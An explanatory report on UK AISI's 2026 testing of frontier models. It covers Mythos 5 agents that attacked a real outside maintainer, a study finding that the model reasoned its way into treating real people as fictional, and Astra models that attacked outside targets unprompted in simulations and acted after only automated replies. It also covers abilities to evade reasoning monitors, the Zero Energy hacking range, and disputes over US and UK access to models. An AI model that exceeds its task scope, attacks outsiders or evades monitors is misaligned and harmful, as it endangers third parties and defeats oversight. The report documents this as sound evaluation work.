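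UK AISI's researchers later tried to separate the model's part in the incident from their own. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the most serious run in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped the agent just before it submitted the malicious code, then edited the summary of its earlier work. In the original run, this summary had described real people as "personas", so the mistaken belief could carry over from one stage of the work to the next. The researchers removed that wording and added up to 16 facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

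Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs when the summary included all 16 facts. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments that he or she was part of the exercise. One was that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the conclusion that let the model continue its task. They suspect that training had rewarded completing tasks too strongly, but they could not check this without detailed information about how Anthropic trains its models. A foreign tester can show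 that a model has a fault like this, but probably needs the developer's help to find the cause.

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent might attack an outsider, and ran most models through each one several times. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise in 60 percent of 500 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 8 percent of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, Claude Opus 5 in 1 percent and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 percent. These results are much stronger evidence than the July runs that Mythos 5 was unusual, because the samples are larger and the agents could not affect each other.

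It is weaker evidence that Anthropic has fixed the problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its behaviour in only 2 percent of runs. The company's newer models were much more likely to suspect this, and models that suspect a test generally don't attack. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

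### What UK AISI changed

The institute ended all related evaluations on the day it discovered the incident and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It then announced permanent changes to its protocols:

- Testers now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these hacking tests. The institute is building controls into its cyber ranges that limit what an agent can reach.
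- It is introducing monitoring that follows a run as it happens and can block an action that goes out of scope.
- Staff have to design each test on the assumption that the agent may try to exceed its instructions, and to check that the agent can solve the task in the intended way.

UK AISI also began reviewing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

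The limits on internet access are probably the most important change, because they work regardless of the model's reasoning. Monitoring is less certain to work. If a monitor relies on an agent's written reasoning, the agent may look harmless when that reasoning wrongly concludes that its target is fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found this problem in a similar incident of its own, in which its monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did.

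The new controls may make the tests less realistic. A closed simulation protects outsiders, but a capable model may notice that it is in one and behave differently. Internet access also allowed testers to see what an attacker with ordinary tools could do. The institute hopes to keep that realism by restricting connections selectively, which is harder than cutting them off. Its success will affect how much others can trust its later results.

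### Who answers for the effects on outsiders

Before publishing its report, UK AISI informed GitHub, worked with the company to remove what the agents had left on the site, and arranged for GitHub users who had dealt with the agents to be told. It also contacted other affected parties. It helped that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had started collaborating with the institute in May.

Outside sources attributed the incident to different organisations. AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists the institute as the deployer, the organisation that put the AI system to use. The headline of MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) attributes it to the companies. The database's attribution is more accurate, because UK AISI set the task, opened the connection to the internet and switched off the classifiers, and only the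 institute could watch the runs and stop them.

Anthropic still bears some responsibility. It trained a model that attacked outsiders far more often than other models did under the same simulated conditions, and it had let UK AISI turn off the classifiers. A developer can reasonably expect the tester to contain a model supplied for dangerous tests, but the tester can also expect a warning if the model is likely to ignore the limits of its task. No public record shows whether Anthropic knew Mythos 5 was likely to do so when it gave the institute access.

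The published agreements don't settle who would be liable for harm to third parties, because Britain's memorandum with Anthropic does not cover it. The institute and Anthropic may have a private contract that divides liability between them, but this would not normally limit what an injured outsider could claim.

Since nobody appears to have suffered a loss, no court has had to decide. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached users in many countries. A victim abroad might then have had to sue the British government, which foreign courts usually treat as immune, with exceptions for some kinds of injury. A British testing law could include a right to compensation, but until one does, people outside Britain depend largely on the institute's willingness to remedy any harm.

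UK AISI investigated its own conduct as the tester and was fairly open about it, publishing its mistakes within a week. Anthropic then worked with it on the follow-up. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group saw versions without the sensitive details. Both had reasons to prefer a particular explanation, since the fault could lie with the institute's test design or the company's training of the model.

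For that reason, the institute also wanted a review by METR, the research organisation whose tasks it had used in its 2024 tests. In August the two were still working out what the review would cover. Anthropic signed its own agreement with METR for an investigation of separate incidents in the company's evaluations. That agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. UK AISI has not published comparable terms, but by November it was giving METR the transcripts of the July runs.

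## The models withheld from Britain in September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting UK AISI test it. Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold their new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. The US government had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October. This is the most direct known example of a developer's home government interrupting an ally's testing, though officials on both sides have said little about it on the record.

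| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, in a public statement |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations | Anthropic, in its launch announcement |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that UK AISI did not get the model before release | Unnamed people, including British officials |
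| September, exact day unclear | UK AISI's director tells a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had access | Henry de Zoete, in a published letter |
| 22 September | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House's request | An unnamed senior US official and one other unnamed person |
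| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed Politico's account | The unnamed official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has reversed its decision | The Telegraph, with no immediate comment from the US government |
| 12 October | The British AI minister announces that UK AISI is testing the latest models | Kanishka Narayan, in a speech |

Everything known about the request itself comes from unnamed people. But they include officials of both governments, so it is fairly certain that the US did ask.

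### Mythos 5.1

Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers to the public. The Mythos version lets vetted researchers do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that Fable blocks, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). UK AISI could presumably use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but it lacked the version with relaxed safeguards and had no chance to report faults before the launch.

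Until then, Anthropic had treated the institute as one of its closest outside testers. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). iTnews' *Anthropic pulls Mythos-class models globally* reported that Anthropic also said it had worked with the institute before launching Fable 5 that month.

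ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time that Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. But Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had not shared its models in advance. This may still be the first time since the two began working together regularly.

Anthropic also limited the European Union's access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing the older Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled that the EU would get access. But the European Commission said that ENISA would not have Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

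### Why Anthropic withheld it

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible, but did not explain why foreign organisations had to wait. According to NDTV Profit, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI an explanation either.

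Some Whitehall officials suspected that the US government had asked Anthropic to withhold the model. The suspicion was unconfirmed when the Financial Times reported it, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language article *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic's announcement fits the suspicion, since a company free to choose its testers would not need to coordinate with its government before adding a foreign one.

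Politico later reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the White House's request so far, and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* went further and said the request had led Anthropic to stop the British from reviewing the model. That may be true, but the press accounts do not date the request. If the White House first made it after 1 September, the request can't have caused a decision Anthropic had already made.

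Anthropic also had its own reasons for caution. In July, Mythos 5 agents in a UK AISI test had attacked people outside the test, and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' systems in separate evaluations. Ticong reports that the company then paused some external cyber evaluations. In Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. But caution about outside testing would not explain why Anthropic gave the model to vetted American organisations and excluded all foreign ones. American influence is the more likely explanation, either through a request about this model or through a condition left over from the June restrictions.

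UK AISI did study Mythos 5.1 later, presumably after its launch. In the institute's simulations after the July incident, the model almost never tried to attack an outsider. Anthropic's 30 percent figure comes from different scenarios, so the two results are not directly comparable. But each result alone would give a very different impression of the model, which is a good reason to want a second tester.

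### De Zoete's letter

Writing to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, UK AISI's director confirmed that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. On 7 September, Byrne (2026) had already complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting, and had then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess. He asked for a reply by 15 September.

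De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro. This is strong evidence that Britain did not have Mythos 5.1, because he had no reason to invent an embarrassing gap in his institute's work. He was relying on what Anthropic had told him about access in other countries, though the Commission's statement about ENISA supports that claim.

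He also played down the damage, writing that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The institute's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

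This argument is partly right. If the leading companies' models improve at a similar pace, testing one shows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do with the others. But the argument is much weaker for faults in a particular model's behaviour. In UK AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so a test of OpenAI's model would not have revealed how Anthropic's behaved.

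### The White House's request

Politico's report of 24 September attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico's sources were a senior US administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

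Neither government has published the request, so it is unclear how the White House worded it, how long US testing was supposed to take, and whether the companies could have given both governments a model at the same time.

ITPro identifies the withheld models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Mint and CNA refer only to new models. The companies had launched all three models two days before Politico's report, so by then it was too late to test them before release. Continuing to withhold them could only have delayed the deeper access that customers don't get, such as access to versions with the safeguards switched off.

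It is also uncertain whether the companies complied. ITPro described the September launches as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But Politico's evidence that Anthropic complied, as other outlets relayed it, concerned Mythos 5.1, and neither company has said whether UK AISI received any of the three later models early. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. According to The Indian Express, ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to any model beyond Mythos 5.1.

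Accounts differ on whether the US request was a new policy. The senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg called the request a change of policy in a report that Business Standard reprinted as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British test of Astra doesn't settle the question, because it would be consistent with an existing policy if US agencies had finished testing Astra before the British began.

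### Whether the August framework put Britain second

A rule about who tests first would most likely be in the voluntary framework for hacking tests, which the White House completed at the start of August. A White House official said the government had met the deadline in President Trump's June order and was discussing the next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

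The framework's text was still secret in September, but the order behind it suggests that the US government was meant to go first, since it gives the government a head start of up to 30 days over other "trusted partners". The US official who spoke to Politico similarly wanted American systems to be secure before the companies shared the models with partners.

However, this sequence doesn't explain what happened in September. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September. If those organisations counted as trusted partners, the government's head start had ended by then, and UK AISI should have been able to receive the model too. The models of 22 September raise the same problem, because the companies had launched them before Politico reported that Britain was still supposed to wait.

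The request also seems to have been broader than the order. The framework concerns hacking and applies only to models that the director of the National Security Agency selects, while the US official spoke of every new frontier model. The government has not said whether the director had selected any of the four models. The secret text may contain a rule about foreign governments, but no official is known to have cited one. On the public evidence, the framework gave the US government access first but did not require the British to wait until after American companies.

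In July, before the White House had finished the framework, CNBC reported that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and organisations could use new models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those decisions themselves. A White House official replied that the government did not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be accurate, because a government can influence who gets a model early without approving its public release.

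### Whether the request had legal force

As far as has been reported, the companies received a request that they could lawfully have refused. The Office of the National Cyber Director advises the president and does not administer export controls. The Commerce Department is mainly responsible for export controls on commercial technology, and there is no public sign that it issued an order about the September models.

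The US government had shown in June that it was prepared to issue an export control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes one that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June and suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The inclusion of employees is consistent with American export law, which has long treated disclosing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even on American soil. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, presumably because it could not quickly tell which of them were foreign.

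The directive evidently covered API access, since Anthropic had to cut off customers who had never held the model weights. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools that called the two models through an API, and to consider disabling or rerouting them until they had confirmed that access was lawful.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that an unreleased model would be exempt. The directive covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic had supplied only to selected partners, and the company's own staff, who work on models before anyone else sees them. As Anthropic described it, the directive also made no exception for allied governments. If the US government issued a similar directive about a model still in development, UK AISI's testers would lose access like any other foreigners.

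It is unclear whether a court would uphold such a directive. A person who uses a model through an API receives its answers while the model stays on American servers, so one could argue that the company has exported only the answers. That argument would be weaker for a helpful-only model, since its answers might contain dangerous technical information. No court is known to have ruled on the June directive. Anthropic complied at once, called the matter a misunderstanding and objected mainly to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

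The June directive probably did not apply to the September models, because it named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the government lifted or eased its restrictions within weeks. ITPro reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access. Anthropic announced that, as part of the resolution, it would work more closely with the government on pre-release testing.

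The government may have attached other conditions that neither side has disclosed. Business Standard cited a Bloomberg report that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after the restrictions eased. An undisclosed condition could have required Anthropic to get permission before giving Mythos 5.1 to the British. It could not have been a complete ban on foreign testers, since UK AISI used Mythos 5 in July and ENISA received it by September. A condition on Anthropic also would not explain a request to OpenAI.

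Anthropic had reason to hesitate before refusing even an informal request. The Defense Department had declared it a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over limits on military use of its models, Fortune (2026) reported. The June directive had taken its best models off the market for weeks. By September, Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of close to $1 trillion, according to Minval Politika, and another fight with the government could have damaged the sale. OpenAI had clashed less with the government, but in June it had agreed to limit the preview of a new release to partners the government approved.

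Politico said the companies had to choose between withholding models from UK AISI and risking the White House's displeasure, according to a Greek summary, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*. Britain could do little to make sharing the models more attractive. Its memoranda with the companies gave it no enforceable claim to a model.

### The American case

The US official gave Politico two reasons. One was that "they're American companies", and the other was that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

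The security argument is reasonable for a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Each additional organisation with access increases the risk of a leak or an accident, so it makes sense for defenders to repair the most important systems first. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in April when it restricted Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse with private companies to deal with software weaknesses, so it was doing at least some of the repair work it wanted time for.

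The Americans could also have cited UK AISI's recent record, though the official is not reported to have done so. In July, the institute let agents act on the open internet for three days before its staff noticed. An American official could reasonably have wanted to see the institute's new controls working before it received another model with the safeguards off.

But the argument is much weaker for a model already on sale, because withholding it from a small group of government testers does little to protect anyone when the public can use it. The argument also depends on the US finishing its own tests quickly. CAISI was small and had lost two directors within months, and a slow American review could take up all the time before a launch. The request would then have kept the British from doing any testing before launch, even if officials had intended only to go first.

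Nationality alone is a poor reason for a restriction, but by using it the administration treated the models partly as national assets, to which the United States should have first claim. On that view, British testing before release is a favour that the US government can grant or postpone.

### The British case

British officials told the Financial Times that withholding Mythos 5.1 pointed to a "wider protectionist shift" among US technology companies, as ITPro reported. National security officials also worried that UK AISI might stop receiving the most advanced models, according to Minval Politika. They feared economic harm too if British companies fell behind in access to the best AI. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to new models.

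In public, the British government was much calmer, and insisted that UK AISI was still working closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, it said that the risks crossed borders and were too big for any one country to deal with. The European Commission had been blunter in June, when it warned that security was a shared problem and that American measures should not discriminate against partners.

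The motive may not have been protectionist, since the US official talked about security and nothing public shows that the White House wanted to help American firms commercially. But the effect could be similar, because selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems while British ones could not. That advantage can be considerable. NDTV Profit reported that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities.

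Politico's report that UK AISI had to wait for American permission came at an awkward time for the prime minister, Andy Burnham. It appeared two days after he met Trump in New York on 22 September, in a week he spent at the United Nations arguing that the institute should have a leading role in AI safety. He wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" between countries and help to write "a single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

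### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Reuters' summary of the report (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026), American developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

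Narayan announced the next day that Britain had been working with the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He avoided saying that Britain had lost it. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) likewise reported that the institute would keep its access "after a White House hold". Bloomberg called the announcement a reversal of a policy that had required White House approval, though it had earlier described only a request. If the companies could lawfully have ignored the White House, Britain needed no formal permission, only an assurance that nobody would punish the companies for cooperating.

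The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan himself credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which had helped ministers and technology executives talk to each other. Neither explanation shows what persuaded the White House. Reuters took the change as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety, and noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. That is possible, but the US government may also have made no concession, having finished the reviews it wanted.

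The terms are as unclear as those of the original request. The reports don't indicate whether the US still expects to test each model first, or whether the change covers restricted models such as Mythos 5.1. They mention only Britain, so ENISA and the testing institutes of other allies may still have to wait.

There is no public confirmation that UK AISI has received any Anthropic model before release since the reversal. Narayan said that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models", but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The White House had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI, not Google, to withhold models, so the British test of Gemini doesn't show that the hold has ended in practice. An announcement from Anthropic or UK AISI that the institute had tested a named model before its launch would be much better evidence.

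Narayan was also due to argue in his speech that Britain needed to develop more of its own technology to have a greater say over AI, according to LBC. In June the government had told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in British AI, with £500 million going directly to companies and £1.1 billion to a plan for hardware. That might strengthen Britain's bargaining position over time, but it is small compared with what the leading American developers spend, and it won't soon produce a British model that could replace theirs. Until then, UK AISI will need American companies to keep agreeing to tests, and the White House not to object.

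## Britain's tests of OpenAI's Astra models

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, as the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that month. The institute also tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, before OpenAI released it in mid-November, so the American reversal in October had a practical effect, at least for OpenAI's models.

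OpenAI rates both models as Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its internal safety rules. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach that level. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to qualify. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, it broke out of a web browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system in the company's own tests.

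### What OpenAI supplied

OpenAI did not say when UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra. The tests were probably in August, since UK AISI based one of them on recent cases of agents attacking outsiders, and its own case was in late July. The institute had limited time and did not finish the part of its monitoring tests in which Astra would have worked as an agent. OpenAI did say that Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had three days with a near-final version.

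UK AISI could read Astra's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning) in at least some of its tests. OpenAI had also switched off its cyber classifiers for the institute, according to The Next Web's September report, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

The dates are clearer for GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that UK AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November with the cyber safeguards off. OpenAI launched the model within about a week of the last run. If the testers had found a serious fault, the company would have had only a few days to fix it without delaying the launch.

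### The September simulations

UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its task when it was stuck. It gave the model difficult hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The whole test was simulated, with other language models writing the response to every command. Astra could not reach any real network, which was a sensible precaution after the July incident.

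Astra attacked outside targets without being asked in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported. AISI published the finding on 28 September.

OpenAI's system card had given lower figures for the same evaluation. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 29.2 percent must come from different runs or a different way of counting. The large drop suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of this behaviour, so testers and customers should write one. Two attacks in 500 runs could still be too many for a company that runs thousands of agents.

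In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra considered the limits of its task in its reasoning every time, so it didn't simply overlook them. It asked the user for permission in 81 percent of cases, but in 27 percent it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

Astra also often suspected that it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified the details that gave it away. The finding is much less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real. UK AISI was running further experiments on this. It pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before attacking in earlier incidents, so a model's belief that a target is fake offers little protection.

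In UK AISI's simulations, Astra behaved worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's headline claim that Astra was better aligned, meaning more likely to behave as its developers and users intend. OpenAI had run a similar test, in which it placed a tempting but forbidden target next to a very hard hacking task. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none.

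Both results could be correct, because the tests involved different targets. OpenAI's test put two services close to the assigned task off limits, while the British test concerned targets on the wider internet. OpenAI warned that a score of zero in its test did not show that Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. Still, the two results are among the strongest arguments in the public record for a second tester, because someone who had seen only OpenAI's result could have concluded that the problem was solved.

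UK AISI found nothing alarming in its other alignment test, which placed Astra in a simulated AI company. Astra never sabotaged the safety research it was helping with and rarely refused to help.

### Whether a monitor could catch it

The institute also looked at abilities that might let Astra evade a monitor that reads its reasoning. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning down. Astra could solve half of the maths problems this way at a difficulty that corresponds to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. Another is controlling its written reasoning. When told to follow a rule about how it reasoned, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples, compared with 48 percent for Sol.

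UK AISI did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitors, and made no claim about it. But the trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the newer model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

OpenAI's access arrangements also made the tests harder to monitor. UK AISI planned to monitor its hacking tests partly by reading the summaries of a model's reasoning that OpenAI's servers send to users, but up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing on long simulated attacks. After July, the institute had promised to follow its agents' work as it happened, but with this model it could not rely on OpenAI to supply the summaries.

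### Zero Energy

In November UK AISI tested whether the Astra models could break into a well-protected company. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which has no planted route to the target.

The designers put weaknesses in the institute's earlier ranges, including The Last Ones, for a model to find. Solving such a range shows that a model can follow a difficult attack path, but not that it could break into a network whose owners had tried to close every path. The designers knew of no solution to Zero Energy, so if every model had failed, they could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network was secure.

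The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on protecting computer networks and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the range's security architecture.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the network's defences, which include separate account systems for the company's offices, management and research, a dedicated computer for administrators' sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the machines. The models began with a connection to the network and a standard set of security tools, but no login. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows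 systems, and they had to prove they had done so by producing a scrambled form of the administrator's password. UK AISI told them the goal but gave no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines cited GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median cost of $168 is a better guide, and is still far less than a security firm would charge for the work.

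These results are much stronger statistical evidence than the three complete runs in ten that made Mythos Preview famous in April. A model with a true success rate of about 74 percent would complete all twelve runs only 2.5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on this range is very probably higher. The difference from Sol is also unlikely to be luck. Even if Sol had made only three attempts, two equally good models would split this way just once in 455 comparisons. These results don't show how the models would do on another network.

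The models' methods surprised the testers more than the score did. The models formed hypotheses about how the defended services behaved, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete said. The institute had been raising its forecasts throughout the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. Because two models solve Zero Energy every time, it can now distinguish models of that class only by their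 speed and cost.

### The misconfigured router and other caveats

The most important caveat is that the builders misconfigured the network's router, which let the models reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. The test was meant to require them to break into the company's outward-facing computers first. The models still had no login, but the institute acknowledged that they had started from "assumed compromise", security specialists' term for the position of an attacker who is already inside.

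The NCSC had helped review the network's design, but the actual network differed from it in a way that helped the attacker, which weakens the claim about hardened networks. The result is also weaker evidence for the second part of OpenAI's Critical definition, which requires an attack from start to finish, because the models skipped the first stage. But OpenAI's own rating does not depend on Zero Energy. The company had also commissioned tests from Irregular, a private security firm. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tasks that use current commercial products and contain no planted flaw.

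Real networks contain many wrong settings that their owners haven't noticed. Specialists spent five months securing the test network and still left a gap. For a company deciding how worried to be, an accidental weakness may well be more realistic than a perfect defence.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against a good security team:

- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection, but no security operations centre (a team that watches for intruders) and no person or AI system to respond to an alarm.
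- UK AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software's security updates dated from before September 2026, so they were at least two months old when GPT-6.2 Astra attacked.
- OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a customer could do with the public product.

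The goal was also narrow. The models had to obtain one secret, and did not have to steal large amounts of data or stay hidden for weeks.

Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack. The test had no employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems found in most companies. The agents had no internet connection, and UK AISI monitored them separately to keep them within the test, as it had promised after July. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and a better scaffold or a larger budget might have improved the results. The institute thinks the models can probably do more than it reported.

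The simulated company ran everything on its own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. It is unclear whether this made the attack easier or harder. The institute plans a new version of the range with stronger isolation and starting positions both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the router mattered.

### A warning based on Britain's own evidence

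The NCSC published a warning with the results. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks without human help. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. However, Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

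Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh also told them to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, repair known flaws within hours instead of days, and replace or take offline old systems they can't repair or monitor.

He admitted that none of this advice was new, and Help Net Security noted that it largely matched what American and other agencies already recommended. OpenAI had also announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. The NCSC could therefore have issued most of its advice without a British test.

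The test gave British organisations a reason to believe the warning. The NCSC had helped review the target network and knew which defences it contained, so Haigh could compare it with the networks his staff see at work. He judged that the simulated company might be better protected than many real ones. A developer's system card can't support that comparison, and developers have a commercial interest in describing their models as powerful. Britain paid for the test, and other countries, including its allies, could read the warning for free on the same day.

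The test with safeguards off will also become more relevant over time, because anyone who holds an open model's weights can remove its safeguards. Haigh cited UK AISI's reporting that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expected open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. The tests may therefore show in advance what hacking ability criminals will have next year.

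That forecast is less certain than it sounds. In July, the AI Security Institute had found that two recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, but it cautioned that this was not a prediction of whether open models would reproduce the larger jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they take longer to do so, British organisations will have more time than Haigh suggested, though it would be unwise to plan on it.

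### What early access is worth if the public learns later

By 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on the market for about two weeks and GPT-6 Astra for almost three months. Such delays are normal in UK AISI's work.

| Model | Release or announcement | UK AISI's own publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
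| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (simulations) | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
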